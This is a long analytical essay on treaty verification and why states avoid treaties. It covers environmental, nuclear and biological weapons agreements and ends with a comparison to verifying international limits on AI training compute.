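Governments accepted treaties on the atmosphere more than a year sooner than treaties on information exchange, which leave little to cheat on, even though emissions from thousands of chimneys are hard for outsiders to measure. This suggests that doubts about verification did not cause most of the delay. Korula attributes the difference to the greater attention that journalists, campaign groups and scientists paid to the atmosphere. Another possible reason is that some of the atmospheric agreements demanded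 little. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, for example, required research and cooperation but no cuts. Many treaties also fell into more than one category, so the averages partly cover the same treaties.

Korula usually had only the dates when negotiators adopted a treaty and when it entered into force for each country, so a government that ratified promptly but had to wait for others to ratify may look slower than it was.

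More seriously, the study leaves out the treaties that governments resisted most. Korula included only treaties that had entered into force, and averaged each country's times over the treaties it had accepted, so a refusal never counted as a delay. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea is missing because it had not entered into force ten years later. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States sponsored the negotiations, which lasted more than a decade, but a new administration found the result unacceptable. Korula's figures show how quickly willing governments act, but not why others stay out.

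Slow ratification held up monitoring under the US–Soviet treaties on nuclear explosions, but it did not always do so under environmental agreements. The countries that signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979 began carrying it out provisionally before it entered into force in 1983. In 1984 they agreed a protocol to finance the network that monitored the pollution, and they contributed about $3.4 million voluntarily until the protocol took effect in 1988. When governments adopted the Basel Convention on shipments of hazardous waste in 1989, they likewise promised not to act against its aims before it entered into force, and set up technical working groups and a temporary secretariat. Military rivals would find it harder to start before a treaty is in force, because the data they exchange may help the other side choose targets.

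### Changing the law first

A government may also hesitate to ratify because it is unsure of its own ability to comply. Korula cites the legal scholar J. G. Starke, who considered this a good reason to separate ratification from signature, since the interval lets a state pass the laws it will need. Federal countries may need longer because the central government may have to consult the states or provinces.

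The United States led the negotiation of the London Dumping Convention of 1972, which banned the dumping of highly radioactive waste at sea. According to Victor, in *Enforcing International Law*, it did so because Congress had already passed a law to stop such dumping. The treaty therefore required no change in behaviour from the United States, or from the many other countries that had never intended to dump waste at sea.

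Verification matters less to a government that has already adopted a policy for its own reasons, because it loses little when another party secretly breaks the treaty. The United States was in the same position with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

American officials have a further reason to settle domestic law before joining an environmental agreement. *Developing a Culture of Compliance in the International Environmental Regime* (Bell 1997) describes how US campaign groups sued agencies that failed to carry out their duties under environmental laws. The courts then imposed timetables and sometimes supervised the agencies directly. Once Congress has written a treaty's requirements into such a law, missing a target can lead to a lawsuit.

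In other countries, a target may be treated more like a goal. Bell, a lawyer who had worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department, thinks some governments probably take on obligations with little or no intention of meeting them, because signing looks good at home or abroad. Others may hope to comply once their economies improve. Many act in good faith but give little thought to putting a law into practice once they have drafted it, and some of these also struggle to enforce their own tax and labour laws. Bell relies largely on her own experience and conversations with other experts, and she notes that data are limited, so her account makes these attitudes plausible but can't show how common they are.

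Norway was one of the Nordic countries that ratified environmental agreements quickly, and it had a reputation as an environmental leader. Yet Korula cites a report that it was likely to miss its commitments under 12 of the 27 major agreements it had joined. A country that joins early and misses some targets may still do more for the environment than one that waits until it is certain it can comply. But the cautious country looks better when judged by strict compliance, even if joining did not change its behavior.

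Chayes and Chayes point out that even developed Western countries have not managed to build regulatory systems they can be confident will work. A government that insisted on being certain of its own compliance would therefore have to stay out of most ambitious environmental treaties.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Researchers had studied verification closely in arms control, but they paid it relatively little attention in environmental agreements until the 1990s. *On Verifiability, and How it Could Matter for International Environmental Agreements* (Greene, 1994) divides verifiability into "monitorability", the ability to observe the activity that a treaty covers, and "assessability", the ability to compare what one observes with the standard that the treaty sets. A promise to "reduce pollution where practicable", for instance, would have low assessability, because even perfect information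 about a country's pollution would not show whether the country had done enough.

How easily outsiders can monitor an activity depends partly on the activity itself, since a few large factories are easier to watch than a million cars. It also depends on whether suitable instruments and records already exist, because governments seldom pay for a new monitoring system for each treaty. Monitoring is also easier in an open country. A government that reports on itself may lie to hide a poor record, but lying is harder if outsiders can see the raw data and talk to the officials who collected them.

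The same promise can therefore be easy to verify in one country and difficult in another. States also differ in their ability to check, since a rich state may have satellites and experts that a poor one lacks. Greene expected this to affect the balance of power between the parties. A poor country might reasonably see strict verification as a system that subjects it to inspections it can't carry out on others.

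The Kyoto Protocol shows how hard both parts of Greene's definition can be to meet. Dannenmaier and Cohen note that its parties promised a result, lower emissions, rather than a particular action that others could observe. Governments would also have to estimate those emissions, because nobody could measure them all directly. Each developed country had to compile a yearly inventory of its emissions, which teams of experts would review.

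Small errors in an emissions inventory matter when the promised cut is small. Suppose a country promises to cut its emissions from 100 units to 95, and its yearly estimate may be up to 5 per cent too high or too low. If it reports 95, the true figure could be anywhere between about 90 and 100, so it may have made almost twice the promised cut or none at all. The problem is smaller if the same error affects the starting figure. A method that always understates emissions by 5 per cent will still measure a 5 per cent fall correctly. Reviewers therefore need to know both whether a country's method is accurate and whether it has changed.

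Where direct checking is too difficult, Greene suggests that negotiators write the obligation in terms of a proxy that is easier to observe. For example, replacing limits on oil discharges with a requirement for separate ballast tanks in new tankers made compliance easier to monitor and assess, and moved the check from the open ocean, where no one was present, to the port.

A party can comply with a proxy and still cause the harm. For example, a well-equipped tanker can still pollute the sea if its crew is careless. The separate tanks worked because they removed the need to mix oil and ballast water, which had been a main reason for the discharges. A climate treaty could require power stations to install certain equipment, which inspectors could confirm more easily than a national emissions total. But emissions might still rise if the country built more power stations.

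Greene suggested that some governments might refuse to join an agreement unless they believed its commitments were at least potentially verifiable, and he called for research into how far this had happened. His suggestion is plausible, but the reviews of ratification delay, published two years earlier, give no example of a government that refused for this reason.

### Montreal's missing reports

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. It originally required parties to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by the same date.

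American supporters of the Montreal Protocol began dealing with domestic politics before it was signed. Before the Vienna Convention of 1985, the general agreement on which the protocol builds, the State Department had cleared the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, the trade representative, the budget office and several others. American officials then worked to build support for the protocol in Congress, in industry and among environmental groups. As a result, many of the people who could have obstructed ratification had already been consulted.

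Four years after the signing, only about half of the parties had fully met the requirement to report their yearly CFC consumption, according to Chayes and Chayes. The parties' group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

Half the parties were failing by a strict standard. Whether they were in substantial compliance depends on what the reports were for. A late report does not harm the ozone layer, but if reports are the main evidence of compliance, a party that does not file one also makes its compliance with other obligations harder to verify. The gap in reporting was tolerable in this case partly because relatively few companies manufactured CFCs, so the other parties could tell roughly what was happening without a report from every country.

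The companies also helped to police the treaty. Bell explains that the large manufacturers that gave up CFCs had developed substitutes, so they had a strong commercial interest in stopping anyone else from taking over the old market. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, with financial and technical help, and trade restrictions encouraged the move away from the old chemicals. By 1997 many of these countries had reduced their use substantially, although their extra time would not run out until 1999.

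Most environmental agreements have had no such inspectors. Victor, who reviewed their verification with Jesse Ausubel in 1992, notes that they mostly rely on parties to report on themselves. Other studies have found that hardly anyone checks the quality of the data or does much with them. GAO's *International Environment* (1992) concluded that the agreements were not well monitored. This weakens the common finding that countries nearly always comply, since the evidence often comes from the countries themselves. Soviet whaling fleets, for example, appeared to comply until their real catch figures were discovered.

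### Would the same approach work for climate?

Victor, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, accepts that governments generally comply with environmental agreements, and that compliance is often perfect where it has been measured. Like Downs and colleagues, he thinks the main reason is that the agreements require so little. His best example is the 1985 European protocol on sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, which required countries to cut emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level within eight years. Several countries had complied almost as soon as they signed, because they were already reducing sulphur emissions to clean up the air in their cities.

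He argues that negotiators learned the wrong lesson from such successes. They came to follow what he calls the "standard model", in which governments agree on commitments first, leave enforcement until later, and then settle for weak measures or none. This does little harm when the commitments are easy. But a serious effort to stop global warming within a few decades could cost trillions of dollars, which would give governments and their companies a much stronger reason to cheat.

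Kyoto followed that pattern. The parties adopted its targets in 1997 but were still debating the compliance rules three years later, when Dannenmaier and Cohen published their report. A senator deciding how to vote in the meantime could not have known what would happen to a country that missed its target. On Iklé's argument about responses to violations, this gap was at least as serious as any uncertainty in the emissions data.

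The order of negotiation affects what governments will accept. By the time the Montreal parties designed their non-compliance procedure, most of the commitments were already in place, and governments that feared being targeted would agree only to a mild version. If they had negotiated the penalties and the commitments together, each would have had to weigh the risk of being punished against the benefit of being able to punish others. Some might have refused to join, a possibility that Victor's criticism doesn't fully account for.

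Bell and Victor disagree about what the Montreal procedure achieved. Bell credits the committee that ran it with arranging solutions for several countries of the former Soviet bloc, although she adds that their success was not yet certain. Victor thinks the committee could handle only minor problems. He says Russia, which had openly violated the protocol, changed course because other governments offered large payments and threatened trade sanctions, and the committee could do neither on its own authority. Both accounts could be right if the committee organised the bargain and other governments supplied the money and threats. In that case, a climate treaty that copied only the committee would probably disappoint.

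Bell also doubts that the Montreal Protocol is a good model for greenhouse gases. CFCs were a small group of identified substances made by a few manufacturers, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every part of the economy. No group of companies has the same interest in reporting everyone who emits too much carbon dioxide.

One of Victor's proposals would make private buyers do some of the enforcement. Under a system of tradable permits, a country that emits less than its limit can sell the difference to one that emits more. Under "buyer liability", the buyer bears the loss if the seller is found to have exceeded its own limit. Suppose a permit from a reliable country sells for $10, and buyers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a permit from another country will prove worthless. They should pay no more than about $7 for the riskier permit. The less reliable country earns about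 $3 less on every permit it sells, so it has a reason to open its records and prove that it complies.

This arrangement still requires verification, because buyers need some basis for estimating the 30 per cent. But they can act on a suspicion without waiting for proof, which suits a treaty whose evidence is largely estimates.

Victor nevertheless expected Kyoto's trading scheme to fail, because governments would first have to agree on how to share out permits worth trillions of dollars. The European Union started trading permits among its members in 2005. This is a limited counterexample, because Victor had treated European institutions as a special case, with enforcement powers that other international bodies lack.

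Dannenmaier and Cohen would rely more on governments to enforce the limits at home. A national regulator has authority over the companies that emit the gases, and its inspections raise fewer objections about sovereignty than those of an international body. They recommend combining incentives and technical help with penalties, and checking a country's international reports against data its regulators already collect. This is sensible if the regulator is independent and competent, but much less reassuring if the government wants to miss the target.

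Victor made a similar point about what he called liberal states. Environmental groups and courts in these countries can hold a government to its promises, so a treaty among them would need less outside enforcement. But their share of the world's emissions was falling, and an agreement limited to them would do little to slow global warming. He therefore proposed that they focus on jointly developing cleaner energy technology that other countries would later buy for commercial reasons. The agreement would still need some emissions limits or price rules, but these would no longer be central, and the parties could tolerate weaker enforcement of them.

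## Does demanding near-certain verification keep states out of treaties?

States have good reason to want strong verification of a deep treaty, but a government that insists on near-certainty may end up with a narrower treaty or none at all. Treaty avoidance means that states stay out of a treaty, narrow it or replace it with a weaker instrument because they cannot meet its demands for compliance or verification.

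A government may stay out of a treaty because it doubts it can comply. Better verification adds to this worry, since other parties are more likely to notice a lapse. A rival may refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more certainty, as the senators did when they wanted a guarantee of finding a single ton of chemical agent. An article on AI agreements in the defence magazine War on the Rocks warns of a cycle in which more access exposes more secrets, attempts to protect them leave some doubt, and opponents use that doubt to demand more assurance.

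Better verification would not have answered every objection. Many senators who voted against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 wanted the United States to be able to test nuclear weapons, and in the 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution the Senate objected to climate targets that left out developing countries.

Negotiators who doubt that a treaty would be ratified can leave out whatever is hard to check, or choose an arrangement that needs no ratification. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, was a political commitment that President Obama did not submit to the Senate as a treaty. This let him avoid a vote he might have lost, but it also made the deal easy for his successor to leave.

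An earlier informal arrangement was just as fragile. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), published by the American research organisation CNA, classes this moratorium as a success that ended in failure. It held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

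### Inspectors who learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state might refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Two rivals in an arms race could in principle agree on the balance of power they would have reached anyway, and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

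Inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. For example, when they visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons, they may learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other offers it a better political settlement in return for restraint. If the second state detects an attempt to arm, it ends the deal. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the second state can make restraint worthwhile if

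[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*A* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *A* is how much better having the new weapon is than suffering the punishment, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side of the formula is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The cheater loses the reward if its attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the other side detects it.

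Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 20, *A* is 60 and *k* is 1. The expected gain is then 5, and a τ of about 0.17 is enough to deter cheating. If the weapon is worth 150 instead of 60, τ has to be about 0.67.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring never needs to be perfect. If detection were certain, a state that cheated would end up roughly where it would have been without a deal, which is worse for it than keeping the deal. A slightly lower chance of detection would therefore still deter it. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a state cannot arm very much before the other side has a chance to react.

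More inspection can also make a deal impossible. Suppose inspectors may visit up to ten sites, and each site adds 0.1 to the chance of detection but gives the inspecting state military information worth 2. Suppose also that once the information is worth more than 10 in total, that state would rather exploit it than keep the deal. The other side can then safely open only five sites. If deterring cheating takes a detection chance of 0.6, the inspectors need six, so no number of sites satisfies both sides. Insisting on all ten would move them further from agreement. A device that halved the information given away at each site would make any number from six to ten acceptable. The scanner at the Votkinsk missile factory similarly could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the others.

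Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. They report that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and sites of the security service that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, since the same service was responsible for concealing weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

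Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if the inspections had not threatened the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is more doubtful, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

The same trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and France insisted on inspections for any limits on air or land forces. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses in a ship's tonnage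 because it believed they would easily notice a large one. It was probably too confident, since a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming, because the rivals had other reasons to arm. Some scholars see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties only because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. This goes too far, because some opponents want to keep a weapon or go on testing it, and no inspection would change their minds.

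### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks faced several of these obstacles at once. At a conference in the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But seismographs could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

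The table shows how many inspections a year each side was willing to accept. The figures come from a Time magazine chronology and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which summarises the official American records.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
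| July 1963 | Willing to leave out underground tests | None |

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The American negotiator Arthur Dean twice spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed he had offered two to four inspections, and Khrushchev accepted. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Khrushchev may therefore have thought the Americans were going back on their offer when they asked for seven, although this was lower than any previous American demand.

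In February 1963 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed that there were about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test, according to notes in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). If one of the 60 events was a secret test and inspectors chose events at random, three inspections would have had a 5 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven about 12 per cent. If six were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would have been about 28 per cent with three inspections, 54 per cent with seven and 92 per cent with twenty.

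Inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events. But General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they could always find the right spot or reach a conclusion once there. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, thought the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series of tests at different locations with no danger of detection.

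Seven inspections would not have made detection near-certain. If deterring a series of six tests required a 40 per cent chance of detection, seven would have been enough and three too few, but if it required only 20 per cent, three would also have been enough. War on the Rocks is therefore right to call both inspection numbers political judgments, even though McNamara's had some technical basis.

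Khrushchev objected mainly to having inspectors at all. In his memoirs he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the kind of fear Coe and Vaynman describe. He also called inspection a cover for spying. Burr and Montford show that this suspicion had some basis, because American officials had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

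The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about much more than the number of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that diplomats met ten times in January 1963 to discuss inspection procedures and seismic stations, until Moscow ended the talks. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment to preserve American superiority. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, but he also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Burr and Montford judge that testimony by the Chiefs against the treaty would have ensured its defeat.

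In July Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The American demand for inspections helped prevent a complete test ban, but even if the United States had accepted three inspections, the Senate would probably not have approved the ban. The limited treaty stopped American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which was a gain for public health. But it also made underground tests routine, so both countries went on developing new weapons. Western governments did avoid an agreement without rigorous controls, which they had thought would set a bad precedent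 for later treaties, according to ADST (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In the 1990s its parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

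Both complaints are reasonable, but more intrusive visits, which might have caught more cheaters, would also have exposed more secrets. War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the Bush administration's position implied that no level of access was both useful and safe.

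Verification was not the only reason for the failure. War on the Rocks also lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research on biological weapons and export controls. VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* mostly blames the United States, which it says "sabotaged" the negotiations at the last moment and then campaigned against new ones. VERTIC promotes verification, so it was unlikely to sympathise with the United States, but it was right to say that other governments were willing to continue.

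The United States stayed in the convention after rejecting the protocol. It was still bound not to make biological weapons, but other parties still faced no routine inspections. Demanding a standard that the draft could not meet therefore left American officials with less information than even a weak protocol would have given them.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention still has no standing international verification regime. Better software could help analysts find suspicious patterns in data about laboratories, but governments and companies would still have to provide much of that data, and the same software could extract other secrets from it. The proposal alone therefore does not remove the obstacle Mahley described.

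### Fear of breaking one's own promise

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, tested experimentally whether policymakers are less willing to join an agreement when they doubt their own country's compliance. They recruited 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' relevant experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. Each participant read about a proposed trade agreement, randomly described either as having an independent body that would promptly punish violators by withdrawing benefits or as having no formal punishment. Participants rated their likelihood of signing on a five-point scale, with each point covering 20 percentage points of probability. The researchers then told them that the United States had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to comply, and asked again.

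The average rating fell by 0.74 points, or roughly 15 percentage points in the estimated chance of signing. Most participants put that chance above 60 per cent before the warning and below it afterwards. The fall was only about 3 percentage points larger when the agreement included punishment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who gave more weight to the future were more reluctant to risk a broken promise, so the researchers suggested that people were worried about reputation or informal retaliation.

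The experiment shows fairly convincingly that experienced officials dislike making promises their country may break, but it is weaker evidence that punishment makes no difference. With only 95 participants, a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. The researchers also reminded everyone that failing to comply could damage the country's credibility, which may have reduced the added effect of threatening punishment. The 50 per cent risk of failure was also very high.

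The researchers did not vary verification or ask about a rival's cheating, so the result bears only indirectly on strict standards. A government that expects a few late reports and minor lapses might estimate its risk of failing to comply at near zero under a substantial compliance standard, but close to 100 per cent under a strict one. If officials respond to that risk as they did in the experiment, a strict standard would discourage honest governments as well as potential cheats, and perhaps more than it would discourage governments that never intended to comply.

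Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, found that countries were less likely to ratify vaguer environmental agreements. The opposite might be expected if fear of falling short kept governments out. The study covers countries' decisions from 1980 to 2018 on five agreements: the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. It scores each agreement's precision on six criteria, including numerical targets, monitoring and review, and sanctions. Ratifying a vague agreement was also associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. Countries were more likely to ratify an agreement that many others had joined, though less so if their institutions differed greatly from those of the earlier members.

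This is modest evidence that precise terms and monitoring need not deter countries from joining. But five agreements give only five levels of precision to compare, and they differ in many other ways. Kyoto's precise targets did not bind developing countries, so most of the world could ratify the protocol without taking on a binding target. The emissions result is also hard to interpret because the ozone treaties were not designed to limit carbon dioxide.

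Kassab and Zaki's theory is less favorable to precision than their data. In their model, countries with weak institutions find it hard to carry out exact commitments. Precision can still attract members if the negotiating countries are developed ones with strong institutions, or a mix of these and emerging economies with moderately strong institutions. But if most have weak institutions, as in negotiations among developing countries, or if countries are spread evenly between weak and strong, negotiators must choose between a precise agreement with few members and a vague one with many.

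### When refusing is the better choice

A state that refuses a treaty nobody can check may avoid giving up a weapon while its rival secretly keeps one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that this risk is greater for the United States because Washington wants to protect the arms control process. It says American governments are reluctant to act on violations, and keep to the "spirit" of an agreement long after their opponents have stopped.

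Slow responses to violations are a serious challenge to Coe and Vaynman's claim that monitoring need not be perfect, because in their model the injured state responds as soon as it detects cheating. The United States took about six years to leave the INF Treaty after first raising concerns about the 9M729 missile with Russia. A violator that expects such a delay has much less to fear from being caught, and better detection would not shorten the delay.

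Weak inspections may also create false confidence. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret biological weapons programme, and a government initially puts the chance that one exists at 50 per cent. A clean inspection should lower that estimate only to about 47 per cent, but politicians may treat it as proof and cut spending on intelligence or defence. Governments can reduce this danger by publishing what inspectors are likely to miss, though an administration that wants to win support for a treaty has little incentive to do so.

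McNamara thought a test ban carried some risk but that having no ban was riskier. His comparison is a better guide than asking whether a treaty is safe in isolation, and it leads to different conclusions in the two cases. The United States kept its freedom to test underground by refusing a lightly inspected test ban, and the Joint Chiefs considered that freedom important. Refusing the biological weapons protocol preserved no comparable freedom, because the United States had already given up the weapons. The refusal protected commercial and defence secrets but did little to prevent one-sided restraint.

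### Treaties that nobody signed

It is hard to say how often strict verification demands prevent agreement. Failed negotiations leave records, but a government that expects a refusal may never propose a treaty. Even well-documented negotiations can be hard to classify. The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 produced a ban on tests in the atmosphere but not a complete ban, so whether they failed depends on which of these was the aim.

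Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using archives and captured recordings to study agreements that governments considered but did not make. These sources can show what officials feared in a particular case, but not what proportion of all possible treaties failed for the same reason.

Studying only signed treaties can make strict standards look better than they are. Suppose one government demands near-certain verification in 20 possible treaties. It signs five, and the other parties keep all of them. Another government accepts weaker checks in 20 similar cases and signs 15. The other parties keep 12 of these and break three. A researcher who looked only at signed treaties would find a success rate of 100 per cent for the strict government and 80 per cent for the lenient one, although the lenient government has seven more working treaties. The strict government may still have done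 better if even one of the broken treaties gave a rival a decisive advantage.

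## How does verifying the use of compute differ from verifying weapons or emissions?

Most arms treaties limit objects, such as missiles, or events, such as nuclear tests, whereas a compute threshold would limit one use of machines that remain legal to own. The chips used to train a forbidden model can also run customer service chatbots or help design drugs, so an inspector who found ten thousand of them would still know very little about whether their owner was complying.

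The table compares compute with four things that governments have already tried to verify. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Missiles | Nuclear tests | Chemical plants | Greenhouse gases | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible from outside?** | Silos yes, mobile missiles less so | Yes, above a certain size | The plant, but not what it makes | Partly | The data centre, but not what it computes |
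| **Countable?** | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Only by estimate | Chips yes, operations only by inference |
| **Mixed with lawful use?** | Little | Little | Heavily | Almost entirely | Almost entirely |
| **Who notices a violation?** | Rival intelligence agencies | Networks of sensors | Inspectors and insiders | Regulators and campaign groups | Insiders and intelligence agencies |
| **How long does a violation take?** | Years | Seconds, after long preparation | Days to months | Years | Weeks to months |
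| **Reversible?** | Yes, by destroying the missiles | No, the knowledge remains | Mostly, by destroying the stock | Very slowly | Only until someone copies the model |
| **Secrets that inspection exposes** | Military | Few, if the sensors are remote | Commercial | Few | Commercial and military |

### What outsiders can count

Compute is useful for verification mainly because a large training run needs a great deal of equipment. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power, cooling and fast connections, and it sits in a building that satellites can photograph. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising ways to check what leading developers do, because they cannot do without it. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are much harder to track.

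Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and set up cameras to check that none left. If export controls kept most advanced chips in a few countries, fewer governments would have to take part.

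Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it, and international inspectors check the accounts. These checks can catch false declarations. When inspectors first checked North Korea's, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

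Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to trace. Chips are harder to trace because they give off nothing when unplugged, and small errors in counting them could matter. Suppose factories have made a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The other 20,000 may have broken or ended up with smugglers. If a forbidden run needs only 10,000 chips, the missing chips could supply two runs.

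Nuclear inspectors have also found that ruling out secret sites takes a long time. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its strongest inspection rules. Nobody treated those 60 states as violators. A compute agreement would probably leave similar questions open for years, and its parties would have to tolerate that.

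Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training runs because distant sensors can pick up an explosion. An international network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. A training run produces no comparable signal. Its heat and power use show only that a data centre is busy, which it could also be if it were running a popular chatbot.

### Telling a forbidden run from a permitted one

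In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places compute somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. He draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe a technology by how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used across the economy and the armed forces, they learn more unrelated secrets, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect arms control to fare worst where both conditions hold. They put cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in this "dead zone", where the only agreement they found was the Biological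 Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Military and civilian uses of nuclear fuel are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else.

Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not classify AI chips. They say most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put chips in the dead zone. Daley is more hopeful because a training cluster is a large industrial installation. A compute threshold is another reason for hope because it depends on the size of a training run, not its purpose. Inspectors would only have to determine whether anyone had used too many operations to train a model, not whether the model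 was military or civilian.

The integration of compute into the economy and national security work is a harder problem. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training. Daley points out that this information could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. An inspector at a missile silo learns much less about the state's economy.

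The history of rockets suggests that a technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to distinguish. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. American analysts could therefore tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the growing differences between missiles and space rockets.

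Something similar might be possible with data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128, for example, might have fast connections internally but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions in text, but not for training a large model across many groups, which would have to keep exchanging large updates. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the connections, but they would not need to see any code. However, the owner could no longer use those chips for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

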